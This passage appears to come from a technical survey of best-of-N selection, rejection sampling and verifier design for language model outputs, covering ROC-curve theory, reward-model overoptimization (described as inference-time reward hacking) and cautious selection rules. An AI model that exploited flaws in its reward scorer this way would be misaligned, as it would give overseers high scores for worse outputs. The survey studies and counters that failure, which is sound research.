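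Mukherjee and colleagues also express the shortfall of rejection sampling in a form that separates the scorer's contribution. With J = T − F (known as Youden's index) and s as the share of outputs accepted, accuracy falls short of 100% by

(1 − p)(1 − pJ/s)

For the moderate filter, J is 0.8 and s is 0.26, which gives a shortfall of 31 points, equal to the false discovery rate in the earlier examples. Once selection has enough freedom for a perfect scorer to reach 100%, more freedom does not change this shortfall. Only a different threshold or a better scorer can reduce it.

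### Why small N cannot predict large N

Scorers A and B have identical ROC curves from the top right corner down to the moderate threshold. A developer who tried rejection sampling at up to 3.8 average draws would therefore measure the same accuracy for both, and could not know that accuracy will stop at 71% with one and 93% with the other. Best-of-N accuracy depends on the whole curve, so it differs between the scorers even with two candidates, but only by 0.6 points.

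Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose a developer knows the accuracy of rejection sampling on a question at every level of average compute up to some limit. Those results fit both a scorer with which accuracy ends at 0% and another with which it ends at 100%. Assuming a concave curve rules out a decline, but if accuracy is still rising at the limit, it could stop improving there or eventually reach 100%.

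For best-of-N, they show that a very small part of the curve can determine accuracy when N is large. Changing the curve only where F is below δ, so that no correct answer scores in that range, changes accuracy at N candidates by at most (1 − p)Nδ. Suppose p = 0.2 and the top-scoring 0.01% of wrong answers outscore every correct one. At 100 candidates, this flaw lowers accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points, which few experiments could detect, but accuracy falls to zero as the number of candidates grows.

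*Whether or Where?* gives a similar bound for graded quality. A flaw confined to the top share δ of scores has little effect until the number of candidates, N, is around 1/δ. A flaw in the top 1% already matters with 64 candidates, because almost half of the selected outputs come from that 1%.

A scorer with higher ranking accuracy can still select less accurately when N is large. With two candidates, the gain from best-of-N depends only on p and the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. This area is 0.90 for A and 0.92 for B. A hypothetical third scorer, whose ROC curve is a straight line from the origin to the point where it accepts every correct answer at F = 10%, and another from there to the top-right corner, has an area of 0.95. It beats B at two candidates, but its slope at the origin is only 10, so its accuracy approaches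 71% as N grows, while B's approaches 93%.

These theorems describe what can happen, but a simple extrapolation may still work over a short range. Iyengar used two to six attempts per issue on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of reported software faults, to forecast the success rate from submitting the highest-scoring of up to 16 patches. A fitted power law was off by 1.6 points on average. Iyengar's own method, which models the score distribution, was off by 3.3 points and was very sensitive to the distribution's upper tail. Replacing the observed tails with those of a normal distribution turned an overestimate of 5 points into an underestimate of 7.

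### Tests on GSM8K and MATH500

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory using Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and verifiers. The questions came from GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of grade-school math problems, and MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems. Each verifier reasoned through an answer and then rated the answer's chance of being correct from 0 to 10. In some tests, the team averaged five ratings to get finer-grained scores.

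They took the first few GSM8K test questions that the small model Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly, then drew and scored 1,000 answers to each. From the scores they estimated each verifier's ROC curve and used it to predict the accuracy of both selection methods. The predictions closely matched the accuracy of simulated selection from the answers. Because the curve and the simulation used the same answers, the match confirms the formulas but does not show whether a curve from one sample can predict results on another.

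On question 58, with Qwen3-1.7B as generator, best-of-N was almost equally accurate whichever verifier was used for up to three candidates, but its accuracy varied by verifier with more candidates. On question 2, with Llama-3.2-3B as generator, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-N at equal average compute with both verifiers. One of those verifiers, Llama-3.2-3B itself, had a curve that was not fully concave, so rejection sampling can be better even when the theorem's concavity condition does not hold exactly.

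The theorems cover one question at a time, while a deployed system usually applies one threshold to every question. Dorner and colleagues therefore also tested both methods on MATH500 and the whole GSM8K test set, using Qwen3-1.7B to generate answers and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B to score them. They stopped rejection sampling after 25 draws and counted a question with no accepted answer as wrong, which puts rejection sampling at a disadvantage. It was still more accurate than best-of-N on both sets when average compute was low, and best-of-N caught up with more compute. On GSM8K, the two verifiers performed equally at low compute and differed noticeably at higher compute, as the theory allows.

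### Precision at the top of the score range

Many judges use a short scale, so the strictest possible threshold is the top score. Iyengar proves that as candidates are added, the accuracy of picking the top-scoring one converges to the precision of outputs in the highest score band the generator ever reaches. The accuracy of picking at random among accepted outputs converges to the average precision of everything above the threshold, which can be higher or lower.

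Iyengar compared the two rules on SWE-Bench Verified, using the same scores for both. The scores were an AI judge's estimates of the probability that a patch was correct. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch beat every fixed threshold tested, so the highest scores were evidently informative in this setting.

The scores were less informative on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Choosing the answer with the highest score from Weaver, which combines several weak verifiers, was correct about 43% of the time, while selection with a single call to an AI judge was correct 46% to 49% of the time. On MATH-500, choosing the highest Weaver score was correct 86% to 93% of the time with 4 to 64 candidates, compared with about 81% for selection by AI judges. These comparisons change both the scorer and the selection rule, so they do not isolate the effect of the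 rule.

*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) gives an exact formula for the accuracy of choosing the best-scoring of N candidates when the score has only a few levels. Let w(s) be the precision of outputs with score s, and Q(s) the share of outputs that score s or less. The chance that the best candidate has score s is Q(s)^N − Q(s′)^N, where s′ is the next lower score. Accuracy is the average of w(s) weighted by these chances. If w(s) never falls as the score rises, adding candidates never lowers accuracy, because it can only raise the best score or leave it unchanged.

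An invented judge that rates answers out of 10 shows what happens when w(s) does fall.

| Score | Share of outputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or lower | 80% | 5.75% |
| 9 | 19% | 80% |
| 10 | 1% | 20% |

Unfiltered accuracy is 20%. The judge ranks outputs quite well overall, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85, but outputs it scores 10 are correct less often than those it scores 9. Best-of-N reaches 69% accuracy with 16 candidates, because a batch usually contains a 9 but seldom a 10. Accuracy falls to 42% with 100 candidates, when most batches contain a 10, and to about 20% with 500. Rejection sampling that accepts both 9s and 10s is correct 77% of the time and needs five draws on average.

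### When more selection makes outputs worse

For right-or-wrong labels, Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N accuracy never falls as N grows on a question with a concave curve. If every question had such a curve, average accuracy over a test set could not fall either. So if it does fall, and sampling noise is not the cause, then on some questions answers in a higher score range must be correct less often than answers in a lower one. This supports Cobbe and colleagues' suspicion that high-scoring wrong solutions caused the decline they saw.

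Wrong answers can dominate the top scores even if they score lower on average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) models best-of-N as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Whether accuracy rises or falls from one candidate to two depends on which kind of answer usually outscores the other. Its eventual direction depends on which kind has the longer upper tail of scores. As the number of candidates grows, accuracy can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

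With normally distributed scores, the rise and fall occurs when correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers the larger spread. Yano and colleagues estimate that the two highest scores draw level at about

N = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If the means differ by 1.5 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the formula gives 90 candidates. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, it gives 66 million. A modest error in measuring the spread can therefore make a decline that occurs within a hundred candidates appear to require millions. The formula also doesn't show where accuracy peaks. At p = 0.2, accuracy in the first case peaks at roughly 44% with about 15 candidates and falls to about 38% by 90.

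*Whether or Where?* reports a controlled experiment that produced this kind of decline. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline with any of them. When they were given only the answer, accuracy with the Tulu reward model peaked at four candidates and was 6.0 points lower at 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). Tulu's top-scoring 1% of answers were 5.4 points more accurate than average when it was given the question, but 3.1 points less accurate than average when it was not.

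When the team masked the question's text but kept its place in the input, Tulu's accuracy peaked at 96 candidates and showed no clear decline, so losing the question's content did not by itself cause the failure. The same switch to answer-only input caused no clear decline on GSM8K with any of the four models. An unfamiliar input format can apparently disturb the highest scores, and the effect depends on the model and the task.

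A pass-or-fail curve can hide declines that appear when quality is graded. Suppose that a good output is worth 1, a mediocre one 0 and a disastrous one −10. Among high-scoring outputs, 60% are good and the rest mediocre. Among the very highest-scoring, 70% are good, 20% mediocre and 10% disastrous. Stricter selection then raises the share of good outputs but lowers average quality from 0.6 to −0.3. *Whether or Where?* proves that the curve of best-of-N quality against N cannot have more turning points than the curve of expected quality against score rank, so selection can smooth out a dip in the second curve but cannot create one.

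Stroebl and colleagues' calculations show that when wrong answers carry a penalty, more attempts can be harmful even if accuracy keeps rising. They found that the net benefit peaks at a small number of attempts, which requires a mixture of easy and hard questions. On a single question, every accepted answer has the same expected value, so extra attempts either always help or always hurt.

Pooling many questions into one ROC curve can also hide the problem. It inflates the area under the curve, as it inflated GPT-5's correlation in Landesberg's data. On SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar found an area of 0.79 for patches pooled across issues but 0.75 within issues. A pooled curve can look concave even if the curves for some questions are not. Best-of-N may then improve at first, as accuracy rises on the questions with concave curves, and decline later as accuracy falls on the others.

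The earlier results sort as follows.

| Result | Effect of more selection | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, reward-model selection on MATH | Accuracy levels off at about 100 samples | Top-scoring answers are only moderately accurate |
| Stroebl and colleagues, short Python tasks | Accuracy levels off | Tests accept some wrong programs |
| Stroebl and colleagues, with a penalty for wrong programs | Net value peaks and falls | Hard tasks dominate later acceptances |
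| Rao and colleagues, mathematics | Share of accepted answers that are wrong rises | Hard problems need more attempts |
| Cobbe and colleagues, GSM8K | Accuracy falls beyond 400 candidates | High-scoring wrong solutions |
| *Whether or Where?*, MBPP+ | Accuracy falls within 32 candidates for some reward models | High-scoring wrong programs |
| Gao and colleagues, best-of-N | Gold score peaks and falls | Graded quality declines among the highest proxy scores |

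This table does not cover the garbled summaries that Stiennon and colleagues obtained with reinforcement learning. The training changed the generator, and with it the base accuracy and both error rates, so a ROC curve for the original generator could not have predicted those summaries.

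## 2025 to 2026: selection rules that do not chase the highest score

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring candidate even when the highest scores are unreliable. With the invented judge whose 10s were less reliable than its 9s, best-of-N was about 20% accurate with 500 candidates, while choosing randomly among the 9s and 10s was 77% accurate. Both rules use the same scores, so when the top scores are unreliable, changing the selection rule can reduce the selection shortfall without a better scorer.

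If the top scores are reliable, though, ignoring them lowers the quality of the selected output. In the bivariate normal model with a correlation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs is on average 1.25 standard deviations better than an unfiltered one, while a random pick from the top 10% is only about 0.88 better. A developer who doesn't know whether the top scores are reliable needs a rule that loses little quality in either case.

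### Reward error and the coverage coefficient

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well any selection rule can do with an imperfect reward model. With the surrogate score and gold quality both on a scale from 0 to 1, the *reward error* ε is the root-mean-square difference between them over the generator's ordinary outputs. *Regret* is how far the selected output's expected gold quality falls below that of a *comparator*, an imagined model that writes better outputs. Regret resembles the selection shortfall, but it is measured against the comparator instead of the best candidate in the pool.

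Regret also depends on how often the generator writes the kind of output that the comparator writes. The *coverage coefficient* C is the comparator's probability of writing an output divided by the generator's, averaged over the comparator's outputs. If the comparator is the generator restricted to correct answers, it writes each correct answer with 1/p times the generator's probability, where p is the generator's base accuracy. C is then 5 when p is 0.2 and 50 when p is 0.02. Lower values of C are better, unlike with the coverage used so far.

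Huang and colleagues prove that every selection rule has a regret of at least ε√C/4 in some cases. With C = 50 and ε = 0.05, that is a loss of about 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale, and more computing time cannot remove it.

### Why best-of-N gets worse

A reward model with a small average error can still have large errors on rare outputs. If its root-mean-square error is ε and it is wrong only on a fraction 1/N of outputs, its error on those outputs can be as large as ε√N, because (ε√N)²/N = ε². Best-of-N mostly returns outputs from roughly the top 1/N of scores, and in the worst case those are the outputs with the large errors. With ε = 0.01, the error could be 0.1 on the top 1% of outputs (N = 100) or 1, the whole scale, on the top 0.01% (N = 10,000).

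Up to constant factors, Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of best-of-N is at most

C × log(1/ε²)/N + ε√N

The first term falls with N because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good output. The second rises with N because of the reward model's errors. With C = 5, ε = 0.01, and the logarithm and constants left out, the sum is 0.53 for 10 candidates, 0.15 for 100, 0.32 for 1,000 and 1.0 for 10,000.

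Even with the best N, the regret of best-of-N in some cases shrinks only as fast as ε^(2/3), while the limit for the best possible rule shrinks in proportion to ε. When ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times larger.

Best-of-N does much better if no output has a very high ratio of comparator to generator probability. With right-or-wrong labels, the ratio is 1/p for every correct answer, and a well-chosen N is close to the best possible. With graded quality, the ratio can vary widely between outputs. For example, a comparator might resemble the generator, except that 0.1% of its outputs are of a kind that the generator writes once in a million draws. The ratio is 1,000 for those outputs and about 1 for the rest, so the average over the comparator's outputs is only about 2, but finding one of the rare outputs takes around a million draws from the generator.

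### The pessimistic algorithm

Huang and colleagues' own rule, InferenceTimePessimism, uses one number for the computing budget, N, and another for the degree of caution, β. It has four steps:

1. Draw N outputs and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the scores' excess over λ averages β, counting scores below λ as zero excess.
3. Go through a set of N outputs one at a time and accept an output with score s with probability (s − λ)/(1 − λ). Never accept one that scores below λ.
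4. Return the first accepted output, or one extra unfiltered draw if the rule accepts none.

Suppose ten outputs have scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 (three of them) and 0.2 (five of them), and β is 0.1. The cutoff is then 0.46, because the scores above it exceed it by 0.54, 0.34 and 0.04 (three times), which adds up to 1.0, or an average of β across the ten outputs. The rule always accepts an output that scores 1.0, and accepts one that scores 0.8 with probability 63% and one that scores 0.5 with probability 7%. If further draws have the same mix of scores, the rule returns an output with the top score 54% of the time. That figure would be 100% with β = 0.02 and 29% with β = 0.3.

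However large N is, the rule is at most about 1/β times as likely to return a given output as the generator is to produce it in a single draw. Suppose the generator writes a certain bad output once in 10,000 draws and the reward model gives it the highest score. Best-of-N with 10,000 candidates returns that output 63% of the time, while the pessimistic rule with β = 0.1 returns it at most about 0.1% of the time.

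Up to constants, the regret of the pessimistic rule is at most ε√C + βC + ε²/β once N is large enough. With C = 5 and ε = 0.01, the best β is about 0.0045 and the sum is 0.07, and adding more candidates does not increase it. However, the best β depends on C and ε, which the developer does not know. If β is too small, the problem of best-of-N returns, and if it is too large, the choice becomes almost random.

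The pessimistic rule helped less in experiments than the theory might suggest. Huang and colleagues used up to 8,192 candidates from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, with four reward models and three sets of questions. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, OASST, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to unfiltered answers, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, ArmoRM, best-of-N raised accuracy slightly more, by 13.1% against 12.4%. The pessimistic rule had the higher average in eight of the 12 combinations, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison used the best β for the pessimistic rule but a fixed, very large N for best-of-N, so it does not show an advantage over a well-chosen N. All the questions had right-or-wrong answers, and the theory predicts that a well-chosen N is enough in that case.

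### Stopping before quality falls

A developer can also keep best-of-N and limit N. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define the *hacking threshold* as the strength of selection at which overoptimization begins. Their HedgeTune algorithm estimates this threshold from a set of outputs that have both surrogate scores and gold labels. The same set can be used for every N, because best-of-N changes an output's probability by a known factor that depends only on N and the output's score rank.

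The search is easy if gold quality has only one peak. Under best-of-N, quality has at most one turning point as the number of candidates grows if average quality has at most one as the score rank rises. This follows from the result on turning points in *Whether or Where?*. Khalaf and colleagues state that best-of-N has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose that outputs are bad below the 90th percentile of scores, good from there to the 99.9th, bad again up to the 99.9999th, and good above that. The chance of returning a good output then rises from 10% with one candidate to 95% with 50, falls to 1% with 10,000, and rises to almost 100% with ten million.

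The same team proposed *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number of candidates, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring one. A developer can therefore set the average number of candidates to a fraction such as 2.5. The method closely approximates the distribution that gives the highest average score for a given KL divergence from the generator. For uniformly distributed scores, its KL divergence exceeds the minimum for the same average score by at most 0.007.

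Choosing N well avoids the decline but gives up any benefit of a larger pool. For the judge with the unreliable 10s, even the best N gives only about 69% accuracy, which is lower than picking at random from the outputs scored 9 or 10.

### Soft best-of-N

*Soft best-of-N* draws N candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(ks), where s is the candidate's score. At k = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as k grows the rule approaches best-of-N. For the ten scores above and k = 5, it has a 59% chance of returning the output that scored 1.0 and a 22% chance of returning the one that scored 0.8. Unlike the pessimistic rule, it can also return one of the outputs that scored 0.2, with a total probability of about 5%.

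*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced the rule and showed that, for a fixed k, its output distribution approaches the ideal one for a KL penalty as N grows, and the remaining divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A larger pool therefore brings the rule closer to that ideal without moving it much further from the generator. For scores between 0 and 1, the rule's KL divergence from the generator never exceeds k, whereas that of best-of-N grows with log N.

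Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, worked out when this helps. They first replace each score by its rank among the generator's outputs, so that only errors in ranking count. Their upper limit on regret for best-of-N depends on the largest squared error on any output. The limit for soft best-of-N depends on an average squared error that gives extra weight to large errors, plus a term, (log C)/k, because the rule sometimes passes over the best output. Soft best-of-N has the better guarantee if large errors are rare, since the average is then much smaller than the maximum, but best-of-N has the better guarantee if the reward model makes no errors. Comparing upper limits doesn't prove which rule does better in a given case.

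The experiment used OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, to answer prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, with up to 256 candidates per prompt and an AI judge providing the gold labels. Changing the reward model affected harmlessness far more than changing the selection rule. With a strong reward model, more selection raised the average harmlessness score from about 0.5 to over 0.8. With a weak one, the score stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.52 under every rule, although large N made best-of-N worse and soft best-of-N reduced that decline.

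Huang and colleagues' weights rise linearly with the score, which is more cautious than an exponential rise. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, combine the two approaches and adjust the degree of caution for each prompt. Their rule is less cautious when few candidates score near the maximum and more cautious when many do. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. The degree of caution depends only on the scores, which makes the rule convenient but also gives a reason to doubt it. In *Whether or Where?*, the spread of the top scores did not help predict where a smaller N would improve accuracy. The two papers measure the shape of the scores differently, so this earlier result does not refute *Best-of-Tails*.

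### A penalty for unfamiliar outputs

All of these rules treat two candidates with equal scores alike. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, also use the content of each candidate to estimate whether its score is trustworthy. A reward model turns each prompt and answer into a long list of internal numbers before it computes a score. The team trained a second, smaller network to predict those numbers for ordinary answers that the generator wrote to GSM8K training questions. The network should predict poorly on answers unlike those, so a large prediction error suggests that the reward model's score may be unreliable too. They multiplied this error by a chosen weight, subtracted it from the score, and returned the candidate with the highest result. Computing the penalty takes about as much compute as computing the score.

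The method reverses an older reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for prediction errors to encourage it to explore unfamiliar situations.

Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and OASST as the main reward model, with up to 512 candidates. On GSM8K, accuracy under plain best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, for each of the three reward models they plotted. With OASST, the penalty removed most of this decline. The table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512.

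| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Score and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The penalty beat best-of-N even at the N where best-of-N did best, which the pessimistic rule in Huang and colleagues' tests did not. But most of the improvement came from preferring typical answers. With 512 candidates on GSM8K, adding the reward model's score to the penalty raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. On MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks, using the score at all made selection worse.

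Some of the gain from the penalty may come from recognizing the usual answer format, which would help less on open-ended writing. On a laundry problem in the paper, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. That answer also lacked the required format for the final number. On another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first.

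The network has to predict the reward model's internal numbers well for ordinary answers but not too well for others. A full-size version predicted them about twice as accurately as lightweight ones, but selection with it was less accurate. Replacing the reward model's internal numbers with those of a randomly initialized network also lowered accuracy, from 81.0% to 74.9% at 512 candidates with the penalty at 80% of the total weight.

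### The case for best-of-N

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute how much of this is necessary. Block is also an author of the other two papers that bear that name here, including the one that found best-of-N suboptimal. The new paper makes two main changes to the theory:

- It measures success by *win rate*, the chance that the selected output is better than a random unfiltered one, instead of by expected gold quality.
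- It measures the reward model's error by how often the score and gold quality disagree about which of two ordinary outputs is better, instead of by squared error.

Sriraman and Block argue that both changes are closer to practice, because developers usually train reward models on pairwise comparisons and often evaluate chatbots by win rate. Neither squared error nor pairwise error implies the other. Doubling every score creates squared error, but it creates no pairwise error and doesn't change which output best-of-N selects. Tiny errors among outputs of almost equal quality can scramble their order with almost no squared error.

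Let e be the pairwise error. Up to constants, the win-rate regret of best-of-N is at most N × e × log(1/e), plus a term for how much of the comparator's output is too unlikely to appear in N draws. Sriraman and Block prove that no rule can guarantee a regret more than a logarithmic factor lower. So best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal for graded quality as well as for right-or-wrong answers.

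The two theories differ because a win counts the same whatever its margin. Suppose ordinary outputs are worth 0.50, a slightly better group is worth 0.51, and a rare group is worth 1.00. A selector that always returns a 0.51 output wins almost every comparison, and so does one that always returns a 1.00 output, but the second has almost twice the expected quality. In Huang and colleagues' hardest cases, best-of-N loses because of errors on rare outputs. These outputs have a large effect on average quality but little effect on win rate, because they appear in few pairs.

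Whether win rate is a good goal therefore depends on whether the size of a quality difference matters, or only its direction. It is reasonable for a chatbot whose answers are all acceptable and differ in style, but poor for medical advice, because it counts a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one each as one loss. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee high expected quality.

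Large N still fails under the new assumptions, because the term N × e × log(1/e) grows with N. Both theories also give very loose limits at realistic error rates. At e = 0.2, where the score orders 80% of pairs correctly, the limit (ignoring constants) exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, with four candidates. These results can explain why quality falls, but a developer cannot use them to choose N.

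Sriraman and Block propose preventing the decline by picking at random from the top 1/M of candidates by score. With ten candidates and M = 5, the rule picks one of the top two with equal probability. Once M is fixed, drawing more candidates makes the cutoff more precise but no stricter. The rule amounts to rejection sampling with a separate threshold for each question, set to accept one output in M. It is much simpler than Huang and colleagues' algorithm, and for some problems its win-rate regret is smaller by an arbitrarily large factor. The paper is purely theoretical, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain dominant where a decline at large N is not a concern.

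### Gold labels and the remaining shortfall

Each main rule has a setting that controls how much weight it gives high scores, and the right value depends on how wrong those scores are. Without gold labels, a developer can only guess the right value.

| Rule | Use of gold labels | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic algorithm | To compare values of β, or to estimate the reward error | At least ε√C/4 in the worst case |
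| Best-of-N up to the hacking threshold | To find the best N, from outputs that have both scores and labels | Good outputs that only a larger pool would contain |
| Soft best-of-N | To choose k | Some low-scoring outputs get through even when the scores are right |
| Penalty for unfamiliar outputs | None to train the predictor, but some to choose the penalty's weight | Errors in ordinary-looking outputs, and good outputs that look unusual |
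| Random choice from the top 1/M | To choose M | The rule cannot tell good from bad within the top group |

Choosing the wrong setting can lower accuracy as much as choosing the wrong rule. With the caution penalty on GSM8K, accuracy at 512 candidates was 72.5% when the penalty had 20% of the weight and 81.0% when it had 80%. On the other two sets of questions, the penalty worked better alone than at the weight that was best for GSM8K.

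Rules that use only the score also cannot exceed the average quality of outputs at whichever score level has the best average, however many gold labels the developer has for tuning. For the judge with the unreliable 10s, the best such rule returns only answers with a 9 and is correct 80% of the time. Doing better requires a scorer that separates the correct 9s from the wrong ones.

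## 2025 to 2026: stronger judges and panels of judges

A developer can improve a scorer without training a new one by using more computing time for judging. One model can check each candidate many times, or several models can vote on it. Both approaches brought large gains on questions with definite answers. They help less when judges make the same mistakes, because extra votes then repeat them.

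### Checking each candidate many times

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had one model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, write answers and check them itself, without an answer key. The system worked as follows for each question:

1. The model wrote 200 answers.
2. It checked each answer 50 times. In each check it rewrote the answer as a theorem with supporting proofs, searched it for errors, and gave a verdict of right or wrong. An answer's score was the share of checks it passed.
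3. If the top three answers scored within 5 points of each other but disagreed on the result, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair. The system returned the answer that won the most pairings.

The comparisons help because language models often overlook an error unless they know where to look, and errors are likely where two answers diverge. The table shows how many questions each method got right. The questions include 15 from AIME, an American mathematics contest. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, serves as a comparison.

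| Method | AIME 2024 (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Most common of 200 answers | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| 200 answers, checks only | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
| 200 answers, checks and comparisons | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| o1-preview, one answer | 7 | 428 | 131 | 95 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the full method beat voting on all four sets. On AIME, 11 of the 15 questions had a correct answer among their 200 answers. Voting failed to select a correct answer on seven of those 11, and the full method failed on three. On one of the 11, only one answer was correct, while 124 gave the same wrong result. The correct answer passed 98% of its checks, compared with about 36% for the common wrong one.

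On MATH, the checks without the comparisons did slightly worse than voting. The judge was too lenient, and the top three candidates passed nearly 90% of their checks on average.

Zhao and colleagues found that, on questions with at least one correct candidate, accuracy rose with the size of the pool, although one would expect a larger pool to contain more wrong answers that fool the judge. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer that is also rigorous, and so easier to verify. They tested pools of up to 200 candidates, whereas the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues built in 2021 lost accuracy only beyond 400.

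The full procedure would cost about $650 per AIME question. Dropping weak candidates after ten checks reduces this to about $200, and checking with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash reduces it to $12. But with Flash as the checker, the system got 456 MATH questions right, fewer than voting did.

### Weighting many weak verifiers

Developers can combine several mediocre scorers, as earlier researchers did with ensembles of reward models. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 open reward models and AI judges. A plain average gives bad scorers as much influence as good ones. Averaging the ten reward models that ranked highest on a public leaderboard selected worse answers than majority voting did. Weights fitted to a large set of gold labels worked much better, but few developers have such a set.

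Their system, Weaver, estimates the weights mostly from how often the verifiers agree with each other. It first turns each score into a vote to accept or reject, and discards verifiers that seem uninformative. It then assumes that verifiers err independently once we know whether an answer is correct. Under this assumption, two verifiers i and j both accept an answer more often than chance would predict, by

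p(1 − p) × J_i × J_j

where J is a verifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. Weaver estimates p, the base accuracy, from gold labels on 1% of the data. Suppose that p is 0.5 and that the excess is 0.08 for verifiers A and B, 0.08 for A and C, and 0.04 for B and C. Only one set of positive values fits: J is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B and C. Weaver solves a larger system of such equations approximately. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by that verifier's T/F, so a vote from A counts for more than a vote from B.

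Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets.

| Selection method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Perfect selector | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

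Weaver gained 19.3 of the 23.5 points that separate the first answer from perfect selection, or about 82%. A model with 400 million parameters, trained to imitate Weaver's scores, kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computing needed for verification by more than 99.9%.

The independence assumption fails when verifiers share mistakes. Two verifiers that accept the same wrong answers agree unusually often, which raises their estimated accuracy and gives both too much weight. The gains also may not carry over to other data. In Iyengar's comparison on GPQA, which used a larger set of questions and the slightly older Llama 3.1 70B as the generator, Weaver's score selected a correct answer less often than one call to an AI judge did.

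### More judging or more candidates

Judging uses computation that could generate more candidates instead. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two uses on AIME 2025, with a 32-billion-parameter generator. A verifier that reasons in writing needed over 50% more computation to check 32 answers once than the generator needed to write them. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that only outputs a number added 2%.

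Choosing the best of 32 answers with the small verifier alone gave 60.8% accuracy, below the 66.6% from voting, because the verifier gave some wrong answers very high scores. Summing the scores of candidates with the same result, then returning the result with the highest total, raised accuracy to 68.8%. Such hybrids of voting and scoring beat the reasoning verifier when total compute was no more than roughly that needed to generate 32 answers. With more compute, extra candidates added little and the reasoning verifier did better.

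A verifier can also score all the candidates together. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small network to score each answer using the generator's internal representations of every answer in the pool. This improved best-of-64 accuracy on mathematics by up to 6% over strong baselines. The network scored 16 candidates in 0.006 seconds, while a language model instructed to pick the best took about 130 seconds. Both teams' methods use agreement between final answers, and essays and research plans have no final answers to compare.

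### When more votes lower precision

Under the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, the majority of a large enough panel is almost always right if the judges err independently and each is right more than half the time. Real judges tend to be fooled by the same answers, so their errors are not independent. Iyengar models this by giving each answer a probability q that a randomly chosen judge accepts it. As judges are added, the chance that a majority accepts the answer approaches 100% if q is above one half and zero if q is below. A wrong answer that fools most judges is therefore more likely to pass a majority vote than to pass a single judge.

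Let T₁ and F₁ be the true and false positive rates with one call, and T_k and F_k the rates for a majority of k calls. With enough candidates, success approaches the filter's precision, as in the formula for resampling. Voting lowers that ceiling exactly when

F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁

that is, when it multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones. The table shows two invented cases with a base accuracy of 20%, in which 95% of judges accept any correct answer. One call has the same error rates in both.

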